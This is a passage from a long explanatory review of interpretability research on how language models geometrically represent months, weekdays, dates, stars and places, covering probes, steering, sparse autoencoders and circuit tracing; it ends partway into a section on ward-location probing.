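When the model answers "What month is six months after August?", its activation at the token "August" lies on a circle of months. By about layer 15 of 32, attention has copied "six" to the last token, and information about August arrives there over the next few layers. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two into 14. Later layers turn this number into a month. A probe can reliably find a circle of months at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

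To find where the addition happens, the researchers trained a search procedure to pick out a few directions in the activations (eight for months) that carry one part of the question. If these directions carry the starting month, copying their values from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. Just before the layer 18 MLP, this worked for 93% of pairs in the months task. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 points, but the researchers could now copy the answer as a unit.

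The evidence that the intermediate result is a number comes from copying it between tasks. Copying the layer 18 result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make it write 14. Over 60% of the transfers into sums produced the expected number, counting an odd error where the model wrote 114 instead of 14. None of them made the model more likely to write the name of a month.

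In these transfers, questions whose answer is March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum behind them. A circle of months can't represent that difference, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it. When Llama had answered a question wrongly, as it does with "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), the transfer still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

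The model represents a sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, which fit the decimal system rather than the calendar. For 14, the first three cycles show that the number is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these cycles on ordinary sums and then used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. This worked well on average, but the researchers had to enlarge the signal tenfold, and it had little effect on some questions, such as which month comes three months after January.

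Researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Each neuron's response repeats at a fixed interval. One with an interval of 10, for example, responds to both 06:00 and 16:00. Two others track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to the neighbouring answers.

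Weekdays fit less well, possibly because they have no standard numbering. The researchers had to count Monday as 5 to predict the results of copying between tasks, but steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days. They did not study questions that count backwards, or how the later layers convert 14 into February.

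### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly describe different stages. Both find a circle at the month's own token and a circle of answers late in the network. Moving November to March on the first circle would change the answer even if the model then looked up March as 3 and added 5. Likewise, the circle that Engels and colleagues saw in layer 25 could come from converting a number back into a day. Feucht and colleagues do contradict the suggestion that the model gets from the first circle to the second by adding angles.

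They contradict it only for one model. Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to the Llama 3 8B that Engels and colleagues tested, but they saw the clear circle of answers in Mistral, which could work differently.

One piece of evidence about how models add months does depend on the set-up. A model that adds angles should find a question no harder when the answer falls in the next year, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 was right every time when the sum was 12 or less and only 55% of the time when it was higher. Some of those intervals were as long as 24 months. With intervals of up to 12 months, the range in the earlier experiment, Llama 3.1's overall accuracy was 82%, which implies that it correctly answered about two thirds of the questions that cross into a new year. Llama 3 8B had missed only one of these 78 questions. The wording differed, and the earlier study counted the highest-scoring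 month as the answer even if another word scored higher. Errors on questions that cross into a new year may therefore be weaker evidence about the method of addition than the transfers between tasks are.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

If a model uses a circle as a continuous scale, the points between two days should mean something. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue for a general link between representation and behavior, and report that the distance between two points on such a curve matches the difference between the outputs those points produce.

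Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found little evidence that points between the days on the circle represent times in between. Adding a clock time shifted a weekday's activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

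The researchers then gave the model sentences to complete with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large shift in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model encodes the time of day at the weekday's token, but not in the positions between days on the circle.

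Steering also changed the output in steps. When the researchers moved an activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The smooth changes in the earlier study appeared only when they steered near the output, where few layers are left to sharpen the difference between one day and the next. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, but it didn't disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names.

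Weekdays may be unusually well suited to steps, because there are only seven and text rarely refers to anything between them. Dates are different because each month has about thirty.

### Fitting shapes to dates and durations

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare several candidate shapes for the same activations. An earlier version of the paper was called "Shape Happens". The researcher gives every item a number $y$, such as its position in the year from 0 to 1, and defines each shape by how far apart two items should be:

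| Shape | Ideal distance between items $i$ and $j$ |
|---|---|
| Line | $\lvert y_i - y_j \rvert$ |
| Logarithmic line | $\lvert \log y_i - \log y_j \rvert$ |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta))$, where $\delta = \lvert y_i - y_j \rvert$ |
| Clusters | 0 within a category, 1 between categories |

1 January and 31 December are the two dates farthest apart on a line, but they coincide on the circle, where dates half a year apart have the greatest distance, 2.

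The method then finds the linear projection $W$ of the activations, here to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. Its score on items $x_i$ that it did not use for fitting is the stress,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \bigl(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j \rVert - d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the ideal distance. The shape with the lowest stress wins. When the researchers shuffled the numbers among the items, stress was consistently high, so the method doesn't simply find whatever shape it looks for.

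The prompts described three people and asked about one of them. For example, each person took a bus on a different date, and the model had to name who went first. Across models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, a circle generally fitted dates best, and a logarithmic line fitted durations and frequencies best. On a logarithmic line, the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to seven months. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the logarithmic fit may be an artefact, because they spaced the durations in their prompts logarithmically.

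More broadly, they report loops for quantities that repeat, such as times of day, and clusters for categories. The shape also depended on the question. When the same kind of prompt about dates asked who was born in spring, the activations at its end clustered by season instead of forming a circle.

Several shapes usually scored well on the same data, and the best one often won by a small margin. The researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to establish a clear winner for each task, and they think a model might hold several valid shapes at once. They also tried the method on world cities, where a sphere narrowly beat a flat map in all three models tested. This supports Davis's objection that longitude should not have ends.

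To test whether the models use these shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the date's activation in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, only along the directions their method had found. In the three tasks they tried, accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the noise covered only two dimensions. Noise in randomly chosen directions had no detectable effect until it covered about a hundred dimensions. Noise in later layers reduced accuracy less, perhaps because information about the date had already spread to other tokens.

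This shows that the model depends on the information in those few directions, but not that the dates have to form a circle, since noise there would blur the date whatever shape they formed. Working out who took the bus first requires an order running from January to December, and a circle isn't the obvious shape for that because it puts December next to January.

Across tasks, models were more accurate where the best shape fitted better, with a correlation of 0.56, but this held only for the three Llama models that beat guessing. The results for durations show that a model can have a shape without being able to do the task. Guessing among three names would be right a third of the time, and only the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better, at 62%. The four smaller models tuned to follow instructions scored between 9% and 32%.

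### Reading order from a curve

A model needs only the order of two dates to say which is earlier, and a single direction can encode that order even if the dates lie on a curve. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, studied this in a network with one attention layer, which is small enough to analyse completely. The network reads a sequence of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, has to output the largest so far. To do this, it has to compare numbers and remember which one is the largest.

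Comparison alone would be simplest if every number had the same direction $p$ and larger numbers had longer vectors, so that number $i$ was $a_i p$. But then the network couldn't name the winner. Its score for output $j$ would be $a_i (p \cdot U_j)$, where $U_j$ is the output vector for $j$, and the same $j$ would score highest for every $i$. The network therefore needs a second part, $r_i$, at right angles to the first:

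$$E_i = a_i\, p + r_i .$$

In the trained network, the numbers lay on a curve. Its longest direction gave their order, and the remaining directions identified each number.

The researchers tested this by editing one part at a time. Suppose the largest number so far is 300, and they replace its order part with that of 700. The network should still output 300 when 500 arrives, because 300 now ranks above 500. If they replace the identifying part instead, the network should output 700 until 500 arrives and then switch to 500. The order edit had its intended effect at 40% of the relevant positions and changed the number's identity at under 1%. The identity edit worked at 92% and changed the order at under 3%. The order edit failed most often when the numbers were close together.

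An ordinary ridge probe recovered the numbers' values with an $R^2$ of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction the network used to compare them. A probe can therefore put numbers in nearly perfect order by reading mostly from directions that play little part in the comparison. The same could be true of any probe that reads years or latitudes.

The network is a toy, but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen, a full language model, also represents numbers on a curve and compares them along a single straight direction. If dates work the same way, the direction a probe uses to date historical figures may not be the one a model uses to decide who lived first. Both studies used plain numbers, so testing this would require repeating the same edits with years.

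## The night sky as a sphere

Seen from Earth, the stars seem to lie on the inside of a sphere, and astronomers give each one two coordinates like those of a place on the ground. Declination corresponds to latitude. Right ascension corresponds to longitude and runs from 0° to 360°, where it starts again. If a model stored these coordinates on two straight scales, neighbouring stars on either side of 0° right ascension would be far apart in its map.

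In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) had already fitted a globe to a model's activations for places on Earth, by training probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict landmarks' positions in three dimensions instead of their latitude and longitude. Excluding about 7,000 landmarks that the model put in the wrong country, the average error was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth. A probe with thousands of weights may be able to turn the same activations into either a globe or a flat map, so this result doesn't show that the model has a globe rather than a flat map. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) hints that text embeddings represent longitude as a loop. The recovered longitudes of populated places correlated with the true ones at 0.93 when the scale did not start from the lowest longitude.

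### 188 objects, 25 prompts

Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich compared the two shapes directly in *Sky Sphere Representation in Language Models* (2026). They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts about what lies nearby, such as "in the night sky X borders". They ran the prompts through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and averaged each object's activations over all 25.

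From the largest principal components, typically the top eight, a linear regression predicted each object's place on a sphere of radius one. For declination $\delta$ and right ascension $\alpha$, that place is

$$x = \sin\delta, \qquad y = \cos\delta\,\sin\alpha, \qquad z = \cos\delta\,\cos\alpha .$$

With eight components, the regression fits eight weights and a constant for each of the three coordinates. These 27 numbers leave little room to memorise 188 positions. The researchers predicted each object's position from a regression fitted to the other 187.

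The scores were significant in all but one model. Depending on the model, the best $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median angular error was between 12° and 21°, compared with 90° for random guesses. The 88 official constellations are about 22° across on average, so the regression usually put an object within a constellation's width of its true position.

Leaving out one object is an easier test than leaving out a whole region, because the object's neighbours stay in the training data. Eight components can't hold 88 directions at right angles to each other, so the regression can't simply be adding up a separate label for each constellation. But a few broad groups, such as "far southern" or "seen in winter", could still account for some of the score.

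### Flat chart or sphere

A high $R^2$ on the sphere doesn't rule out a flat chart, because their coordinates are similar. Over most of the sky, $\sin\delta$ increases almost linearly with $\delta$, and right ascension is correlated with $y$. The coordinates differ most where right ascension jumps from 360° to 0°. Alpheratz and Scheat, two corners of the Great Square of Pegasus, are only about 14° apart in the sky, but their right ascensions are 2° and 346°, so a flat chart puts them at opposite edges.

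Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this jump to separate the two shapes. They took the squared distance between every pair of objects in the top eight components and fitted it with

$$\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2 \approx \sum_{k} \beta_k\,(k_i - k_j)^2, \qquad k \in \{x, y, z, \alpha, \delta\}.$$

Squared distances are convenient because contributions from perpendicular directions add up. If the activations contained a flat chart, neighbours on either side of the jump would be far apart and $\beta_\alpha$ would be positive, but it was zero or negative. The sphere's coefficients stayed clearly positive, even without the north–south coordinate that the two shapes share. The researchers left out constellations that straddle the jump because these have no single right ascension on the chart.

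This is clearer evidence of a curved map than Tiblias and colleagues found for cities, where a sphere did only slightly better than a flat map. But it covers only the eight leading components, and a model could still store right ascension as a straight scale elsewhere in the activation.

To check whether the models instead have a three-dimensional map of where the objects really are, Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether more distant objects lie further from the centre of the fitted layout. They didn't expect a map drawn to scale, because the stars' distances differ by a factor of up to about a thousand and a constellation has no single distance. The correlations were weak and inconsistent, and only Llama's reached significance, barely. Objects whose names are common in text tended to lie slightly closer to the centre, especially constellations. The only robust pattern was that constellations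 lie further out than stars.

A separate direction also distinguishes stars from constellations, and it is often one of the largest components. The wording of the prompt can shift activations along this direction. In Mistral Large 2, the word "borders" shifted them towards constellations, and a prompt about how astrophotographers find an object shifted them towards stars.

### The map and the answer

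On general prompts, the sphere almost disappeared from the leading components. $R^2$ was close to zero with eight components. It was higher with 32, but still far below the score on prompts about neighbours, and it declined in later layers. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a place's location made little difference to their probes, but those probes could use the whole activation, not just its largest components.

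A prompt such as "in the night sky X borders" ends just before the name of a neighbour, so X's position helps predict the next word. The model's map of the sky may become prominent only when it helps with prediction. The wording could also help simply by making clear what the name refers to. Mimosa, for example, is a star in the Southern Cross, but also a plant and a drink.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the exception among the seven models. The sphere is much harder to decode from it than from models of similar size. Plain prompts were unusual input for this model because OpenAI trained it on a special conversation format, but the sphere became even harder to decode when Berdnikov and Liokumovich put their prompts into that format.

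The models that reason before answering, including gpt-oss, were asked for the right ascension and declination of 100 objects other than constellations. All of them placed most of the objects within 1° of their true positions, far more accurately than the decoded sphere, which was off by 12° to 21°.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The models could reason before they answered, and some obscure stars were left out because a model reached its reasoning limit. The regression also had to place constellations, which cover too much sky to have an exact position. It used only a few of the thousands of dimensions in an activation, so the others could contain precise coordinates. Still, the model evidently has a better record of the facts than the sphere. It has probably learned the digits from catalogues and recalls them much as it recalls "Dublin".

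Models can state positions on Earth precisely too. In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash placed a location in Innsbruck an average of 316 metres too far north, and its answers varied by less than 20 metres in either direction. Probes on Llama-2 typically missed by hundreds of kilometres, but that result comes from a different model and a much longer list of places.

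A probe can also do better than the model's own answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested whether a one-billion-parameter Llama model could identify rhetorical parallelism. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.93 out of 1, but the model scored 0.18 when asked. A model may therefore be able to state more or less than a probe's accuracy suggests.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich say that the sphere's role in the model's computation remains unclear. One test would be to move Vega's activation across the sphere to Sirius's position and see whether the model then names Sirius's neighbours. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that, for other concepts, moving along a fitted curve changes the output in a natural sequence, while moving in a straight line between two points passes through regions that produce unnatural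 outputs.

Even if this worked for named stars, the model might represent them only as separate points on a sphere, and the space between them might not represent anything. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern for weekdays. Activations from nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday clustered at the seven days, leaving the arcs between them empty.

### Why text could produce a sphere

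Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether the statistics of text could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues addressed this by extending the theory that explains the circle of months. They assume that how often two objects appear together in text, relative to chance, depends only on the angle between them in the sky. As with the months, rotating a mode then gives another with the same eigenvalue, so the modes come in families.

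The simplest useful family contains patterns, such as "how far north", that are high at one point in the sky and fall smoothly to a low at the opposite point. Every rotated version is a mixture of $x$, $y$ and $z$, so the family has three independent members, and plotting them against each other gives a sphere. The next family has five, including a pattern that is high at both poles and low around the equator, and the one after that has seven. Mathematicians call these patterns spherical harmonics and number the families by degree, with the simplest family here as degree 1. They play the same role on a sphere as slow and fast waves do around the year.

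Text determines which family comes first. If $t$ is the cosine of the angle between two objects and $C(t)$ their normalised co-occurrence, the eigenvalue for degree $\ell$ is

$$c_\ell = \frac12 \int_{-1}^{1} C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt,$$

where $P_1(t) = t$ and $P_2(t) = (3t^2 - 1)/2$. As an invented example, let $C(t) = t + t^2$, which is 2 for objects at the same point and 0 for objects 90° apart. Then $c_1 = 1/3$, $c_2 = 2/15$ and all higher values are zero. The three coordinates of the sphere come first, followed by the five patterns of degree 2.

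Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation is "not a sphere" but a set of spherical harmonics. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because $x$, $y$ and $z$ are still present. The extra patterns bend the sphere into further dimensions, just as the second wave bends the circle of months into a Pringle shape.

### The prediction in the models

Storan and colleagues looked for the higher harmonics in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. They used 16 principal components from the layer of each model where position was easiest to decode. To check the assumption, they measured how much of the variation in similarity between objects' activations is explained by the true angle between the objects. They also fitted positions on the sphere, this time without leaving any objects out.

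| Model | Similarity explained by angle | $R^2$ of fitted positions | Harmonic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.93 | clear |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 | clear |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.90 | clear |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.87 | clear |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.90 | clear |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | 0.84 | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.63 | weak |

In Mistral Large 2, the first four modes were mainly of degree 1, the next four were mainly of degree 2, and degree 3 appeared after that. Degree 1 took up four modes instead of three because the direction separating stars from constellations was mixed in. After rotation to fit the real sky, the degree 1 pattern had a median cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true positions, an error of about 14°.

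The 0.63 for gpt-oss is well above the roughly 0.1 that sixteen meaningless components would give on 188 objects, so gpt-oss probably encodes something about position. But position has little to do with which objects have similar activations.

The higher harmonics were a new prediction, and finding them in five models supports the theory. But they would appear whenever similarity depends mainly on angle, so their presence in the activations can't show that they came from word counts.

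### Four old star guides

Storan and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in text. They took 24 public-domain astronomy books and counted how often objects appeared within 30 words of each other. In four of the books, objects close together in the sky appeared together significantly more often. All four are observing guides, published between 1866 and 1912, that lead the reader from one object to the next. Together they contain about 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to include in the analysis.

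Word vectors computed from these four books placed the objects on a rough sphere. The average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The median was 0.68, an error of about 47°, so this map is much less accurate than the one in Mistral.

The way the books were selected makes the result less impressive. The researchers chose books in which co-occurrence was correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects, and the formula for $c_1$ measures almost the same thing, so some degree 1 structure was close to guaranteed. Degree 2 is a fairer test, and the result there was weak. The score was 0.39, while 5% of shuffles scored above 0.35.

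The small amount of text could explain the vagueness. When Storan and colleagues simulated larger collections with the same underlying statistics, they needed 32 to 64 times as much text to match Mistral's accuracy. That is about 4 to 8 million words, which a large model could plausibly have been trained on.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. A 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, partly because star names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually refer to something else. *Astronomy for Young Folks* (1922), which covers the same famous objects month after month, also showed no relation.

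Storan and colleagues' theory answers part of Berdnikov and Liokumovich's question, although they write that it answers the question. It shows that text organised like a star guide can produce a sphere, and it correctly predicts further structure in most of the models. But the proofs apply to fixed word vectors, and language models are trained on far more general text than star guides. The theory doesn't explain how a prompt about neighbours brings out the statistics of one small genre, or why gpt-oss, which was presumably trained on similar text, has such a weak sphere. A more direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes star guides, and check whether the sphere forms in both.

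## Place-name features and relative location

A probe combines thousands of numbers in an activation to predict a position. Researchers can also map each number separately to see whether it forms a pattern. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, released in 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026, did this for towns in Britain, Italy and the United States. They started from Tobler's first law of geography, the principle that near things tend to be more alike than distant ones. If a model encodes places without regard to location, a number in one town's activation should be unrelated to the same number for a nearby town.

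### Measuring a pattern on a map

They tested this with Moran's I, a standard measure of spatial autocorrelation, which is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Suppose place $i$ has the value $x_i$, the mean over all $n$ places is $\bar x$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Then

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(x_i - \bar x)(x_j - \bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

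Two neighbouring places add to the total if their values are both above the mean or both below it, and subtract from it otherwise. Values scattered at random across $n$ places give $-1/(n-1)$ on average, which is practically zero when there are thousands of places.

As an invented example, take four towns along a road with the values 4, 3, 1 and 0. The mean is 2, so the deviations are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The three pairs of neighbours have the products 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the weights sum to 6 and the products to 6. The squared deviations sum to 10, and

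$$I = \frac{4}{6} \cdot \frac{6}{10} = 0.4 .$$

With the same values in the order 4, 0, 3, 1, high and low alternate and $I$ is −0.93.

A number that encodes only group membership can have a high $I$, just as it can have a high $R^2$, and so be mistaken for one that encodes position. For example, suppose 100 towns lie along a road that crosses a state border halfway, and a number is 1 for every town in the first state and 0 for every town in the second. Only one of the 99 neighbouring pairs differs, so $I$ is 0.98, even though the number carries no information about where a town lies within its state.

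### Southern Italy, Wales and big cities

De Sabbata and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, prompts containing the names of 6,294 places in the UK, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Many names are ambiguous (Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo), so each prompt also included the UK country, Italian province or US state. They took activations from an early, a middle and the last layer and averaged them over the prompt's tokens.

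Each averaged activation has 4,096 entries. The researchers call these entries neurons, but they aren't the MLP neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark studied. Of the 12,288 entries in the three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3. One entry in the early layer was high for New York State and Northern Ireland, and in Italy it rose steadily from north to south. An entry in the middle layer differed between several large cities and the places around them.

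Most of these entries mixed unrelated patterns, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to separate them. It expanded each activation from the middle layer into 32,768 features. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One picked out Wales, another picked out all of southern Italy, and a third was high for big cities, including London, Milan and Pittsburgh. Others were still mixed, such as one that responded to both north-east Italy and north-west England.

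Only 67 features, or 0.2%, passed the test for a spatial pattern, mostly because the autoencoder left nearly all its features unused. 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name, and of the roughly 154 that ever responded, about 44% had a spatial pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the low percentage, that the model may represent geography in a sparse and diffuse way.

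The autoencoder was also hardly sparse. Its design allowed up to 2,048 features to be active for each place, but only 154 were ever active, so the limit had no effect. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say that the decomposition needs work.

A more serious problem is that every prompt for a Welsh town contained the word "Wales", and averaging over the tokens included that word's activation in the result. A Wales feature may therefore detect the word rather than the location. The southern Italy feature is better evidence because the prompts named only provinces, so something other than a shared region name must connect Bari with Reggio Calabria. Spelling could still contribute, as it did in Garg's tests, since neighbouring towns often have similar names. The study has no baseline for spelling or for the region named in the prompt.

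It would also help to know the scale of each pattern. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how a feature's variation grows with the distance between two points. The paper studies vectors that describe points on the Earth's surface, not language models, but the same measurement could show whether a place-name feature varies from town to town or only between provinces or countries. The paper also cites a finding that autoencoders with a frozen random decoder can match trained ones on measures of interpretability, so a few features that look meaningful on a map aren't strong evidence by themselves.

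### Why an autoencoder cuts up a map

A feature for southern Italy could mean that the model has a concept of southern Italy, or it could be one piece of a continuous map that the autoencoder has divided up. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how autoencoders represent continuous quantities such as years, temperatures and colours.

An autoencoder can represent the circle of months in two ways. Since features can't be negative, the first way uses four, pointing right, up, left and down, which together can reproduce every point on the circle. The second uses twelve, one for each month. For a month at 30° on a circle of radius one, the first way needs two active features with values of 0.87 and 0.50, a total of 1.37, while the second needs one feature with a value of 1. Training a standard sparse autoencoder penalises this total, so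 it favours the twelve separate features, even though the four describe the circle more compactly.

Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution "capture". They use "shattering" for features that divide a curve into separate pieces, and "dilution" for many overlapping features that represent it together. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve even when there were already many more features than dimensions the curve occupies. Most of the autoencoders represented calendar years with some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

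This affects what one can learn from a single feature. Switching off one feature may have little effect if others cover the same part of the map, and turning it up can push the activation off the map altogether. The features differed from one autoencoder to another, but the arrangements matched closely when the researchers compared the autoencoders only on points along a given curve.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried to regroup the pieces. Engels and colleagues had grouped features that point in similar directions, but features from opposite ends of a curve may point in different directions. The new method groups features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. It correctly grouped features for temperature, colour and political bias, although the researchers call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution".

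Their datasets include about 4,000 prompts that give a pair of coordinates and ask for the country, but they don't list geography among the groups they recovered. They describe its shape as a "hierarchical tree" rather than a surface. Asking for a country may bring out that structure, so the tree doesn't rule out a continuous map. For southern Italy, Moran's I can't distinguish a regional concept from a piece of a map either, because both would score highly.

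### From Dallas to Austin

Named regions suit this kind of analysis better, since a place is either in Texas or not. The clearest account of how a model computes a geographic fact is Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

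The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons. The features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they are trained to reproduce the output of the MLPs. For each prompt, the replacement model uses the original model's attention patterns and adds correction terms where the two models differ. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, dropped the weak connections, and manually grouped features with related meanings.

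The resulting graph has two main branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital as the next word. The two branches combine to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't depend on the intermediate step, so the model combines two-step reasoning with something closer to a memorised association.

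The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model produced a word that wasn't a capital.

They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed Texas in the original prompt and activated California, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing one intermediate fact produced the specific new answer that the explanation predicts. Chen and colleagues did not get this kind of result when they edited Tokyo's coordinates towards Buenos Aires. Some swaps with regions that aren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to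 activate the new features more strongly.

The circuit uses Texas only as a link between a city and a capital. It doesn't depend on where Texas is or how far Dallas is from Austin, so it explains less about geography than it might seem to. The same steps would work for "the author of the novel containing Captain Ahab". Lindsey and colleagues chose the example because their method worked on it. They say that they get satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even these graphs show only a small part of what the model does.

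### Places before people

Models seem to learn facts of this kind early. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model, from the first third of its training, and the finished model. It used 160 facts that the finished model answers with confidence. The answer is usually a place in one group of facts, such as a capital or a company's headquarters, and a person in the other, such as a film's director or a company's chief executive.

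The model first reached 80% accuracy on the location facts after about 104 billion tokens of training text, and on the name facts after about 293 billion. Before it reached 80%, the right person was usually among its ten most likely answers but was not reliably ranked first.

The location group is loosely defined and includes official languages, the first relation to reach 100%, and the sports that athletes play. Frequency could also explain much of the difference between location and name facts. Hakimi and colleagues counted how often the subjects and answers occur in a large body of text, and found an average of about 92,000 occurrences for the location facts and about 2,000 for the name facts. The result therefore doesn't show that places are inherently easier to learn than people. The accuracy figures also cover only the first token of each answer, and none of the answers is a number,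 so models may learn coordinates and distances at different times.

### "Near" and "two hundred miles from"

A second study by De Sabbata's group, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026), looks at distance directly. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about 249 UK towns and cities with more than 50,000 people. The clean prompt says the place is "located near the city of", and the model has to supply the city. The corrupted prompts replace "near" with one of 20 distances, from "five miles from" to "a thousand miles from".

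The researchers copied the outputs of the MLPs from the clean run into the corrupted one, for one token and five neighbouring layers at a time. There is no single right answer to these prompts, so the researchers compared the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the effect of a patch is

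$$D(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - D(\text{patched}, \text{clean}).$$

A positive value means that the patch moved the model's predictions towards those it makes for "near".

The effect was strongest in the first layers, at the token that ends the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". It was weaker and more spread out at "miles" and "from". Longer distances generally produced larger effects, except for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles", where the model's predictions were already closer to those for "near". The researchers suggest the model may treat these round numbers less literally.

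This shows that the number affects the prediction, as expected when the number is the main difference between the prompts. It doesn't establish that the model combines the distance with a stored position, because the measured effect includes any change in the next word, whether or not the city it names lies at the stated distance. A stricter test would check whether changing "twenty" to "two hundred" in a prompt about Leeds moves the model's answers from cities around Leeds to cities about 200 miles away.

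The prompts also differ in length. "Near" is one token, while each distance takes at least two, so the patch replaced only part of the phrase. If the researchers matched tokens by position, "near" replaced "two" and "the" replaced "hundred", and part of the effect could come from overwriting the number, whatever replaced it. De Sabbata and colleagues tried padding the clean prompt, but it offered no clear advantage. They published the work as an extended abstract, call the results preliminary, and say they need to test more places and prompts.

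### Which ward is west of which

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested relative location on a much larger scale. They generated nearly two million questions about electoral wards in England's metropolitan districts, such as whether Prescot is west of Todmorden, whether two wards are close, and whether they share a border. The eight models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models.

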